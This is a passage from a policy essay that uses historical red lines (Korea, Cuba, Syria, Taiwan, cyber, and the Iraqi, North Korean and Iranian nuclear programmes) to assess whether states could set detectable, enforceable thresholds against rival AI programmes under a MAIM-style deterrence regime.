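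The warning reached Washington the same day. *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War (3 OCT 1950)* (Thompson) records that the State Department passed it to the Army. By 5 October, the warning had become more precise than anything in the Chinese transcript. Webb's telegram to American embassies, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950), reported that China would send troops if American forces crossed the 38th parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. Vagueness is therefore a poor explanation for the warning's failure.

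A larger problem was that President Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, thought the messenger, Panikkar, was too friendly to the Chinese Communists to be reliable. The Indian History Collective's *Panikkar's 1950 Ordeal* adds that Zhou was assuring him that China had no immediate plans in Tibet, which Chinese troops invaded that October. The threat was also partly public. Zhou had made public remarks on Korea, and Panikkar told him that India's delegate had already read them aloud at the United Nations. Washington had heard the threat in public and in private, but always at second hand, and China was hiding the troops that might have made it believable.

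The Americans had also approved the advance before Zhou spoke, and Sechser notes that scholars therefore disagree about how to classify his warning. Some call it compellence because Washington would have had to reverse a decision. Sechser leaves it out of his data because no American soldier had yet crossed the parallel. American troops crossed within a week of the warning, and Chinese troops entered Korea later that month.

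In early September, while the decision was still open, Zhou could have asked Washington only to stop where it already intended to. A warning then, sent through a government the Americans trusted, would have had a better chance of working, though it is less certain that it would have kept the two countries from fighting. Historians disagree about whether Mao would have stayed out of the war even if the Americans had halted. *An Eye for an Eye*, a study of the signals each side sent, observes that Beijing saw Truman's intervention in Korea and his deployment of the US Navy to the Taiwan Strait as signs of a coming attack on China. An earlier Chinese warning would not have removed that fear.

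#### Cuba, 1962

American officials thought they were warning the Soviet Union in good time. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) transcribes their taped discussion of 4 September 1962. A spy plane had found anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba but no nuclear ones. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, expected nuclear missiles to follow and wanted to declare them unacceptable. He argued that Soviet leaders would find it much harder to send them after such a statement, but would feel bound to defend any already in place.

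The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wanted more general wording, which would let the Soviets hold back without losing prestige. He also feared that mentioning nuclear weapons would cause unjustified panic. But the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that the draft's general phrase, "a significant offensive capability", might cover the 16 Soviet fighter aircraft already in Cuba. The president's opponents in Congress could then have said that the Soviets had already crossed his line.

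McNamara was also reluctant to make a firm statement unless the government had first agreed what it would do. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that after a preliminary study he felt the United States would not have to act if nuclear missiles arrived.

That afternoon, Robert Kennedy later recalled, he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that placing missiles in Cuba would have the gravest consequences. Dobrynin assured him that it would never happen. That evening the president publicly named ground-to-ground missiles but said only that "the gravest issues" would arise if they appeared. On 13 September he went further and said that the United States would act if Cuba acquired the capacity to take offensive action against it, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, a chronology from JFK: The Last Speech.

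These warnings were about three months late. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that Soviet leaders saw the plan for the missiles on 24 May and approved it on 10 June. Some of the missiles were already at sea when the president spoke, and Dobrynin knew nothing about them. Three days after the president spoke, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added short-range nuclear weapons to the shipment. That looks like the hardening that an early warning can provoke, but the documents establish only the dates, not his reasons.

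Michel Tatu, a French journalist who specialised in Soviet politics, thought that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles had he known how Kennedy would react (interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, 1986, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). But Khrushchev was also counting on secrecy. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes his plan to install the missiles without the Americans finding out until it was too late to act. A warning in April would have deterred him only if he had also doubted that he could hide them.

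The September statement restricted Kennedy. In Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), McNamara recalled that when the president saw the photographs on 16 October, he knew he had to act consistently with it. Nobody had worked out what to do, because Soviet officials had been so reassuring. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, the president's advisers thought the missiles made no real difference to the military balance, but he was mainly concerned that inaction after his statement would look weak. On 21 October most of the advisers favoured an air attack. McNamara learned thirty years later that 162 nuclear warheads had been in Cuba by then.

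The Cuban missile crisis is therefore the closest case in the record to Sagan's commitment trap. Kennedy's warning did not restrain the Soviet Union, and it pushed the United States towards an attack over weapons that its own officials did not think decisive. The warning was only part of the pressure, since any president would have struggled to accept secretly installed missiles a few weeks before an election.

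The early warning may still have helped later. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, the president could cite a plain warning in September and the Soviet assurances given in reply, so Khrushchev could not claim that he had not been warned. Khrushchev finally backed down in response to a late threat, backed by a US naval blockade of Cuba. Robert Kennedy delivered the most explicit ultimatum privately to Dobrynin. Washington also promised not to invade Cuba and, in secret, to remove its missiles from Turkey. Without those promises, Khrushchev would have had much less to show for retreating.

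The wording of the American demand also left a gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, both governments took "offensive" to mean weapons that could reach the United States, so the agreement did not cover nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. The Americans did not know these weapons were in Cuba, and Moscow at first planned to leave them there. It removed them in December mainly because it had begun to doubt that it could control its Cuban ally. An AI threshold that lists only the dangerous capabilities known when it is written could similarly miss others.

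In both Korea and Cuba, the rival had secretly made its decision before the warning came but had not yet taken the step it prohibited, so the warning seemed timely to the state that gave it. For AI, the equivalent period would fall between a government's private decision to automate its research and the first outward sign of it. A state that waits for evidence before announcing its red line will often be warning a rival that has already decided to cross it.

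### Syria: a public line and a disarmament deal

On 20 August 2012, a year before the attack that made his warning famous, President Barack Obama was asked about Syria's chemical weapons. He said that seeing "a whole bunch" of them moved or used would cross a red line and change his calculus. He did not specify a quantity or say how he would respond.

The Syrian government crossed the line gradually. By June 2013 American officials had concluded that it had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. The White House responded by promising the rebels military support. On 21 August a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American estimate. Obama decided to strike, then asked Congress for approval and found little support. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined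 the treaty banning them, and by mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared material.

Obama's critics regard this as the classic empty threat. Syria ignored a public warning from the most powerful state in the world, which then did not attack. Syria used chlorine as a weapon in 2014 and sarin again in 2017, so it had either kept some of its stock or made more. Some critics also blame the episode for Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, but that link is speculative, and Russia had strong motives of its own.

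Obama's defenders point out that the threat of force removed far more chemical weapons than bombing could have. American warships were in range, and Syria agreed to give up its chemical arsenal without a strike. His defenders also have some evidence against the claim that a strike would have restored deterrence. The United States struck a Syrian air base in April 2017, and struck again a year later after another suspected chemical attack.

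The US failed to deter Syria from using chemical weapons but then largely succeeded in compelling it to give them up, although Schelling argued that compellence is usually harder than deterrence. The demand was unusually easy to meet because Syria could surrender weapons that had become a liability, keep fighting its war by other means, and present the deal as a Russian initiative. A country ordered to abandon its most valuable AI programme would have none of these advantages.

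If Obama had said that any use of chemical weapons would bring air strikes, the Syrian government might have avoided the small attacks that tested his resolve. If it had attacked anyway, he would have had to choose in the spring of 2013 between bombing on disputed evidence and openly breaking his word. Too little is known about President Assad's reasoning to say which was more likely. The evidence about the American side is firmer. A vague phrase that Obama had used in answer to a question created much of the pressure to act, but very little agreement about how.

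### Taiwan: ambiguity aimed at two governments

The United States has long been deliberately vague about whether it would defend Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 describes any attempt to settle the island's future by force as a matter of grave concern and requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist it, but does not commit American forces to fight. Beijing therefore cannot count on American neutrality, nor can Taipei be sure of American protection if it provokes a war by declaring independence.

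China has not invaded and Taiwan has not declared independence, which is consistent with success. But China may have held back because it lacked the ships to invade for most of that time, and Taiwan may have done so because its voters preferred the status quo anyway.

Ambiguity did not prevent lesser confrontations. In 1995 Chinese officials asked Joseph Nye, then at the Pentagon, how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan. He said nobody on either side knew, because it would depend on the circumstances. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's ports, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. A clear American guarantee to defend Taiwan might have made Beijing more cautious. But the crisis had begun with a visit to the United States by Taiwan's president, which Beijing took as a step towards independence, and a guarantee might have encouraged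 Taiwan to take more such steps.

The two sides also disagree about what the threat is for. Sechser reports Lebow and Stein's argument that Washington saw its threats over Taiwan in the 1950s as deterrence, because it was protecting the status quo, while Beijing saw them as compellence, because they forced it to accept the division of its own country.

The best argument for ambiguity over Taiwan is that a clear commitment could embolden Taipei. This argument applies only partly to AI, because a state that is deterring one rival and has no dependent ally has nobody to embolden. It would apply if the United States were also trying to restrain an ally with its own AI programme, or if American companies would speed up once they knew their government would sabotage their competitors.

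### Cyberattacks: thresholds that stayed vague

Governments have been even less definite about which cyberattacks they would treat as acts of war. NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, but that allies would decide case by case. In 2021 it added that several smaller attacks might together count as an armed attack. This is a sensible answer to salami tactics because it stops an attacker from assuming that each small operation will be judged alone, though NATO did not specify how many attacks would be too many.

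The vaguest and most alarming threat came in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances. These could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" on civilians, infrastructure or nuclear command systems. The passage did not name cyberattacks, but many commentators took it to cover them. No cyberattack has come near that level of destruction, but as with Taiwan, it is impossible to tell whether the threat is the reason. The threat did nothing to stop the theft, extortion and espionage that make up most hostile activity online, because nobody believed that a president would use nuclear weapons over those.

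President Joe Biden tried a more precise warning in June 2021, when he gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. Less than three weeks later, criminals linked to Russia attacked the software company Kaseya and, through it, hundreds of businesses. The list was exact about the targets, but it covered much of the economy and did not specify how the United States would respond. Since the Russian state may not have ordered the attack, the episode is weak evidence against precision, but it shows that a clear line is hard to enforce when the other government can deny responsibility for crossing it.

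An earlier or clearer line might have done more to limit preparations for attack. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had been inside some of the country's infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. The hackers had damaged nothing, and the United States had not said publicly whether access alone crossed a line. A government that found foreign code in its largest AI laboratory would have the same difficulty deciding whether access alone crossed a line, because the access a spy needs to watch a training run is often enough to ruin it.

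## The record: thresholds set for nuclear programmes

Threats against nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for a red line on AI. An enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb, much as a data centre can serve ordinary customers or a bid for dominance. The threatening state wants to act before the programme produces a weapon, so its attack would be preventive. The other state can remove the reason for an attack by halting the programme. Governments have made such threats since the 1940s, but as with other crises, the record probably misses programmes that a private warning stopped early.

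### Which programmes states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted a state as having seriously considered a strike if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised one that never happened, asked another country for help with one, or argued for one in private.

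In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts only a little more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's bombing of the unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. States also considered other attacks but did not carry them out. India planned a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s, and the Kennedy administration discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs into China.

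Attacks on nuclear programmes were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies diverged. The result for past violence looks solid, and a team that reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code on their data in 2020 got the same estimate. The existence of a nuclear programme explains much less on its own. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow to accept Israel, but the two countries had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

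An earlier version of the study also reports that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states accept serious consequences when they feel threatened enough. The individual cases fit this conclusion less well. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and that India feared condemnation. This may be because the data include strikes that governments only considered, so a leader who plans a raid and then abandons it as too dangerous still counts as interested in attacking.

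The military risks of an attack may matter more for AI than these statistics suggest, because the leading rivals have nuclear weapons. States have considered attacking the nuclear facilities of nuclear-armed enemies, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but only Iraq has tried. It fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed.

### Which lines held

While Fuhrmann and Kreps's results concern the states involved, *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) identifies four weaknesses in the lines themselves. A line may be arbitrary, with nothing to distinguish the last permitted step from the first forbidden one. It may also be imprecise, impossible to verify, or incomplete, leaving another route to a weapon open. Most lines that governments have drawn around nuclear programmes had at least one of these weaknesses.

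| Forbidden step | Weakness | How a state got round it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a weapon | Imprecise, hard to verify | Israel promised not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and argued in 1968 that an untested, unannounced one did not count |
| Using civilian technology for weapons | Imprecise | India described its 1974 nuclear explosion as peaceful |
| Testing a weapon | Incomplete | South Africa abandoned preparations for a test in 1977, then built six bombs without one |
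| Building an enrichment plant | Hard to verify | Iran secretly built one under a mountain near Qom |

A test is the easiest of these steps to recognise, since seismographs around the world record it, but a red line at testing permits nearly every step before it. A line at "pursuing" a weapon comes earlier and is much harder to apply. Even with decades of hindsight, two scholars who have listed the world's nuclear programmes disagree about whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan pursued weapons or only explored them.

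The most effective red lines were probably those the United States drew in the 1970s and 1980s against plants for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Such plants are expensive and of little use to a small nuclear industry, so governments had trouble explaining why they wanted one. South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up. But both relied on the United States for protection, so it could threaten to withdraw help rather than to attack. No leading AI power depends on a rival for protection, though some depend on foreign chips.

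### Iraq: attacks with and without warning

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Israel had protested to France, which supplied the reactor, but it gave Iraq no ultimatum and named no point at which it would strike. Fuhrmann calls the raid a "bolt from the blue". France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had it under safeguards. Israel had approached Iran about a joint strike on Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1977, two years before the revolution that made the two countries enemies, and Iranian aircraft slightly damaged Osirak in September 1980.

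Silence suited Israel for the reasons set out in Trager's model. Iraq had a single essential facility above ground, and a warning would have given it time to strengthen its defences or start again elsewhere. Whether the raid slowed Iraq down is still disputed. It closed one route to a bomb, but Iraq then put far more effort into enriching uranium in secret. American aircraft bombed the programme in 1991 but left some sites untouched because the United States did not know they existed.

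Israel announced its threshold only after the raid. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, declared that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, so every later government in the region had early, public warning. Syria responded by disguising the reactor it built at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel discovered the reactor when it was nearly ready.

Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. Bush refused, partly because an attack with "no warning or announced justification" would cause a severe backlash. Israel then bombed it in September 2007, again without warning, and did not officially admit it until 2018. Israel's silence let Syria's president pretend that little had happened, and he did not retaliate. A public ultimatum would have made that pretence harder. Begin's warning had not stopped Syria from building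 the reactor, but secrecy around the attack helped to keep the crisis small.

In the 1990s the United States tied its threats to whether Iraq let United Nations inspectors do their work, which was easier to observe. It fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant in January 1993 to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, and bombed Iraq with Britain in December 1998 for similar reasons. The inspectors left just before the 1998 bombing and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years, so by enforcing the threshold the two governments lost their best means of checking whether Iraq was complying with it.

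#### How poor visibility leads to mistaken wars

That loss of information mattered in 2003. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in weapons, and that a threat can deter that decision. Its model predicts peace when the investment is perfectly visible, because a state that knows it would be attacked before its weapon was ready does not start building. If the investment may go undetected, the state may try to present a finished weapon as a fait accompli, and its adversary, expecting this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

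A simplified example shows how much the decision to attack depends on detection. Suppose a deterrer would lose 100 if its rival acquired a weapon and 30 if it fought a preventive war, which would always succeed. It sees an even chance that the rival has a secret programme. Its intelligence agencies would find a real programme 80 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a programme falls to one in six. The expected loss from waiting is then about 17, less than the 30 from war, so the deterrer does not attack.

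If the agencies would find a real programme only 40 per cent of the time, their failure to find one lowers the chance of a programme only to 37.5 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is then 37.5, so the deterrer attacks. In five out of eight such wars, there would be no programme to destroy.

Greater fear has the same effect as poorer intelligence. Even with the better agencies, a deterrer that expected to lose 200 instead of 100 would attack after finding nothing, and would be mistaken five times in six. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that the attacks of September 2001 made an Iraqi bomb seem more dangerous to the American administration, because Iraq might give it to terrorists, and also weakened the administration's trust that its agencies would notice a threat in time.

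The United States made its demands of Iraq clear. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of serious consequences. Inspectors returned, but their results were ambiguous. On 17 March 2003 President Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave the country, and the invasion began three days later. Iraq was already below the threshold, with no nuclear, chemical or biological arsenal to give up, but it could not prove this, and Saddam had preferred to keep his other enemies unsure whether he had such weapons.

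The political scientist David Lake argues that both governments deceived themselves, Washington by ignoring evidence that the programmes had ended and underestimating the cost of the war, and Saddam by misjudging American resolve. Debs and Monteiro reply that a rational government could have made the same decision on the information available. The two accounts are largely compatible, because weak evidence leaves more room for self-deception. On either account, Iraq needed a way to show that it had not crossed the existing red line, and a clearer line would not have helped much.

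In the same example, if the deterrer loses only 5 by using sabotage, instead of 30, it attacks whenever it puts the chance of a secret programme above 5 per cent. Its agencies would have to be able to find about 95 per cent of real programmes before finding nothing gave it enough reason to hold back. MAIM relies on forms of attack that would do the attacker much less harm than war. By this reasoning, states that adopt it need much better intelligence than the United States had about Iraq, or they will attack many laboratories that have done nothing forbidden.

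### North Korea: a threshold that kept moving

North Korea had a weapons programme, and the United States never attacked it. In 1993 the IAEA found irregularities in North Korea's nuclear accounts and asked for special inspections, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That November President Bill Clinton said publicly that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb. American intelligence agencies already suspected that it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, so it may have crossed the line before he drew it.

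The following spring North Korea unloaded its reactor at Yongbyon and could extract more plutonium from the spent fuel. The United States drew up plans to bomb the site. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said that the administration had been prepared to risk war. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and found a way to end the standoff, and in October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production under inspection. In return it was to receive fuel oil and two power reactors.

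The threat probably helped, but North Korea also got something in return for stopping, as the Soviet Union had over Cuba. The freeze lasted eight years. It stopped work at Yongbyon, but North Korea began looking into uranium enrichment elsewhere, and the deal collapsed in 2002 when the United States accused it of doing so.

North Korea then quickly took the steps that had nearly caused a war in 1994. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month, and extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel. In May 2003 Bush said the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. In February 2005 North Korea announced it had them. On 3 October 2006 it said it would test one, and an American envoy replied that the United States would not live with a nuclear North Korea. North Korea carried out the test six days later.

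On the day of the test, Bush moved the red line again, warning that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to other states or to terrorists. North Korea was then helping Syria build the reactor at al-Kibar. Israel destroyed the reactor eleven months later, and the United States took no military action against North Korea.

Debs and Monteiro attribute the contrast with Iraq to the harm a war would do. North Korea could bombard South Korea with conventional artillery, and a bomb would change less for the United States, which already had few good options against the North. In the example above, if war would do the deterrer more harm than the weapon would, the deterrer should not attack even when it is certain the weapon exists. North Korea could see this as well as Washington could, so the warnings had little credibility, however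 early or exact they were. Each abandoned line may have made the next less credible, but war would have been too harmful from the start. This problem would be greater for a threshold set for a Chinese AI programme, unless the threatened response was much milder than war.

### Iran: a precise line and its aftermath

The best test of a precise threshold came in September 2012. In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that the only peaceful way to keep Iran from getting a bomb was to set a clear red line for its nuclear programme. "Red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war," he said. He cited Kennedy's line over Cuba among his examples, but it is a poor one because it came too late to keep the missiles out.

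Netanyahu gave more careful reasons for where he put the line. A bomb needs enriched uranium and a detonator, he argued, and Iran could make the detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which foreign intelligence might never find. Enrichment took years and needed thousands of centrifuges in large plants that Israel could see and hit. The IAEA also published the quantities of enriched uranium, so anyone could follow Iran's progress. He divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages and said the line should fall before Iran finished the medium stage. He drew it with a marker pen on a diagram of a bomb (Goldman 2012, *Iran Could Have Nukes by Next Summer, Netanyahu Warns U.N.*).

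Netanyahu's speech gave no figure in kilograms, but analysts worked out that he meant about 240 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. He was fairly exact about the forbidden act but vague about the response, and did not say that Israel would attack if Iran passed that amount.

#### Staying below the line

Netanyahu expected Iran to finish the medium enrichment stage by the summer of 2013, but it did not. IAEA reports put its stockpile of gas enriched to 20 per cent at about 91 kilograms in August 2012 and 196 in November 2013. By then Iran had made about 410 kilograms in all, but it had turned much of this into oxide for reactor fuel. Most people understood the red line to exclude the oxide. Iran could have turned it back into gas, but that would have taken time and inspectors would have noticed.

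The line restrained Iran's stockpile, but over the same period Iran expanded parts of its programme that the line did not cover. It raised its number of installed centrifuges from about 11,000 to about 19,000, including a faster model, and kept building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium. With more centrifuges, Iran could get from 240 kilograms to a bomb more quickly, so the same threshold gave less warning than before.

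Even that success is uncertain. Iran had started converting its uranium to oxide several months before the speech, and it had other reasons for caution, including sanctions and the approach of new negotiations. Still, its stockpile stayed under the limit for more than a year, even though Iran produced enough uranium to go well over it. Outside evidence could hardly show much more in favour of a precise line. The line worked partly because Iran and Israel could both read the same numbers.

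The United States did not adopt Netanyahu's line. President Barack Obama said that Iran must not have a weapon, while Netanyahu would not allow it the capability to make one. Jacques Hymans and Matthew Gratias, who compared the two positions, think Netanyahu's position assumes that a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium is practically equivalent to a bomb. If turning the uranium into a weapon is a serious obstacle, Obama's line was safer than it looked, even though it allowed Iran to get closer to a bomb. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, objects to the emphasis on a line because he argues that governments prefer tangible indicators and neglect the goals that give those indicators their meaning. His objection is fair, but a threshold based on another government's goals would be much harder for either side to check.

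An interim agreement in November 2013 stopped Iran's enrichment to 20 per cent. A full agreement in 2015 limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, under close inspection, in exchange for relief from sanctions. In 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement, although Iran was complying. He also restored the sanctions, so from Iran's point of view, staying below an agreed threshold had not protected it.

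#### A vaguer threat and two attacks

Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In April 2021 it blamed Israel for an explosion at its Natanz plant and, days later, used the occasion to announce that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. By the following year its stockpile exceeded Netanyahu's 2012 line on any reading, but Israel had not bombed the plants.

The American threat in these years was deliberately general. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, noted that every president since George W. Bush had kept all options on the table, but Iran was so far from a bomb that none had to decide what would trigger them. By December 2021 Iran needed perhaps a month to produce enough material for one, and Brewer and Miller urged the Biden administration to decide which advances it would use force to prevent. Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, was still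 urging Washington in August 2024 to identify and declare a red line.

Iran made more progress under this vague threat than under the precise one, but the wording may not be the reason. The 2015 agreement had rewarded Iran for restraint, and its collapse removed that reward, which would have encouraged Iran to advance its programme however American threats were worded.

In the spring of 2025 Trump gave Iran about sixty days to reach a new agreement. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day, shortly after the deadline and two days before another round of talks. Netanyahu said Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. In 2012 he had warned against relying on intelligence agencies to detect such steps. American intelligence officials had testified in March 2025 that Iran was not building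 a weapon. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, a few days after Trump said he would decide within two weeks whether to attack.

Iran had therefore faced a deadline for a deal, but no stated quantity or activity that would trigger an attack at that moment. It might reasonably have believed it was safe at least until the next meeting. The strikes damaged its plants, but a store of highly enriched uranium survived underground, and Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. Debs and Monteiro had predicted in 2013 that a limited strike would be very unlikely to end the programme.

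The war that began on 28 February 2026 followed more forceful warnings and vaguer demands. In January Trump threatened Iran over its killing of protesters, sent a fleet, and said the next attack would be "far worse" if Iran did not make a deal. The United States wanted Iran to dismantle its missile programme as well as its nuclear one. On 20 February Trump set a ten-day deadline. A week later Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full verification. American negotiators gave a much gloomier account of the talks. The next day, with more talks due on 2 March, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

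American officials afterwards gave reasons for the war that included Iran's missiles, its navy, its allied militias, its oil and the hope of a new government. In April Trump said that he did not care about the buried uranium. If the attackers had all these other aims, staying below a nuclear threshold would not have kept Iran safe, and it may be a mistake to treat the war as a failure of deterrence. Netanyahu had for years been urging American presidents to attack.

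Critics of a strike had long predicted costs like those that followed. Fuhrmann had listed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz among the possible consequences of bombing Iran's plants. Iran blocked the strait in 2026, causing a worldwide fuel shortage, and the conflict had not ended nine months after the first strikes. Two attacks during negotiations have also made American assurances harder to believe, and any government promised safety in return for limiting its AI programme would know about them.

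### Where AI differs

Netanyahu chose enriched uranium because it was indispensable, slow to make, hard to hide and easy to count. AI has no equivalent. Large data centres are visible and vulnerable, but they are more like the centrifuge halls than the uranium, because they show only what a country could produce. A government could watch one for months without learning whether its computers were running AI systems to answer customers' questions or to design a successor. Physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computing would let AI systems take over their own development, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given result. A laboratory can also copy a finished model to another site before an attack, whereas uranium has to be physically moved.

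AI has no inspectorate either. The IAEA weighed Iran's stockpile and published the result, so Israel could see that Iran had kept it below 240 kilograms. Without such a body, each government would rely on its own spies, and Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken attacks under that condition. Creating an inspectorate would be difficult even if governments agreed on what to count. Saddam had feared that inspectors would reveal where his other arms were, and a laboratory would have similar fears about its models and methods.

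Finally, private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas the governments of Iraq, North Korea and Iran ran their own nuclear programmes and could halt them. A company could automate its research before its own government understood what had happened. A rival state would then have to decide whether to hold that government responsible, as Biden had to after the Kaseya attack. The company's customers would also complicate enforcement. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but it didn't cut off any electricity because Osirak was a research reactor. A commercial data centre, of the kind attacked in the 2026 war, may serve hospitals and banks in several countries, whose governments would have their own reasons to object to a strike.

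## Measurement: whether an AI threshold can be detected and enforced

A threshold for AI, like Netanyahu's line on Iran's uranium, must be tied to something a foreign government can observe and stop. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis expands this requirement into seven conditions for deterrence and judges MAIM against them.

Three of his conditions concern the line. A rival must be unable to reach the feared result without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. Two more concern the threat. The rival must believe that the deterrer is both able and willing to carry it out. The last two are that the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and that the rival's leaders must respond to incentives.

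Abecassis thinks the red line is MAIM's biggest problem. His second concern is that sabotage might only delay a programme. He is a little more hopeful about leaders, because he thinks some would refuse to risk an enormous investment on a project that a rival might wreck, even if the odds slightly favoured going ahead.

### Where a government could draw the line

A government could draw its line at any stage of AI development, from chip manufacturing to the use of finished systems in research. The table compares five possible thresholds. Its entries are rough judgements because no government has yet tried to enforce any of them by threatening sabotage.

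| Threshold | Can a foreign state see it? | Can a rival cross it in small steps? | Time left afterwards | Harmless work it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Yes, mostly | Yes, but slowly | Years | Nearly all advanced computing |
| Large chip clusters | The buildings, but not their use | Yes, by spreading chips across sites | Months or years | Most commercial AI |
| Computing used in training | Only with records or inspectors | Yes, with smaller runs and better methods | Probably months | Many ordinary models |
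| Dangerous capabilities | Rarely, without testing the model | Yes, as models improve generally | Little, since the capability already exists | Useful programming and biology tools |
| Automated AI research | Rarely, without access to the laboratory | Yes, one task at a time | Disputed: months or much less | Little, if the line is full automation |

Drawing a red line at an early stage of AI development makes violations easier to detect and leaves more time to respond, but it forbids much more. Abecassis proposes drawing the line at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing in data centres, so that states deter one another from developing advanced AI at all instead of waiting for its last stages. He acknowledges that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

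Rivals have already crossed the early lines, which is a drawback the table omits. The chip plants are running and the big data centres are open. A government could either forbid only further growth beyond some size, which would be an arbitrary limit of the kind Altman and Miller warn about, or demand that its rival close what it has, which would be compellence. Barnett and Scher, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that countries could dismantle data centres and chip plants as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922. But those powers had negotiated a treaty that limited all of them.

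Chip fabrication is also hard to use in a threat against one rival, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use. China could hardly threaten that supply without threatening Taiwan, and the dispute over AI would then become part of the much older dispute over Taiwan.

#### Seeing the building but not the work

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that China is racing ahead and prepare to sabotage it, but China is actually about to open a national cloud computing service.

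Even good intelligence would produce many mistakes of this kind. Suppose a country has 50 large data centres and is doing forbidden research in one of them. Foreign agencies would recognise that one 90 per cent of the time, and would wrongly suspect each of the others 10 per cent of the time. On average they would suspect about five innocent sites, so the chance that any given suspect was the right one would be less than one in six. To raise that chance to one in two, the agencies would have to cut their false alarm rate to below 2 per cent.

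Arnold is equally worried about missing a real danger. He thinks advocates of MAIM rely too heavily on chips, computing and data centres, when new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after building it with far less money and equipment than comparable American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted they were surprised.

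The main weakness of a threshold based on the computing used in a training run is that AI can become more capable without a larger run. If a better method halves the computing a model needs, a rival can build the forbidden model without exceeding the limit. Developers can also improve a finished model considerably with further training or better tools. Barnett and Scher point out that if a dangerous capability needed only a little extra training on an existing model, foreign governments might get no warning.

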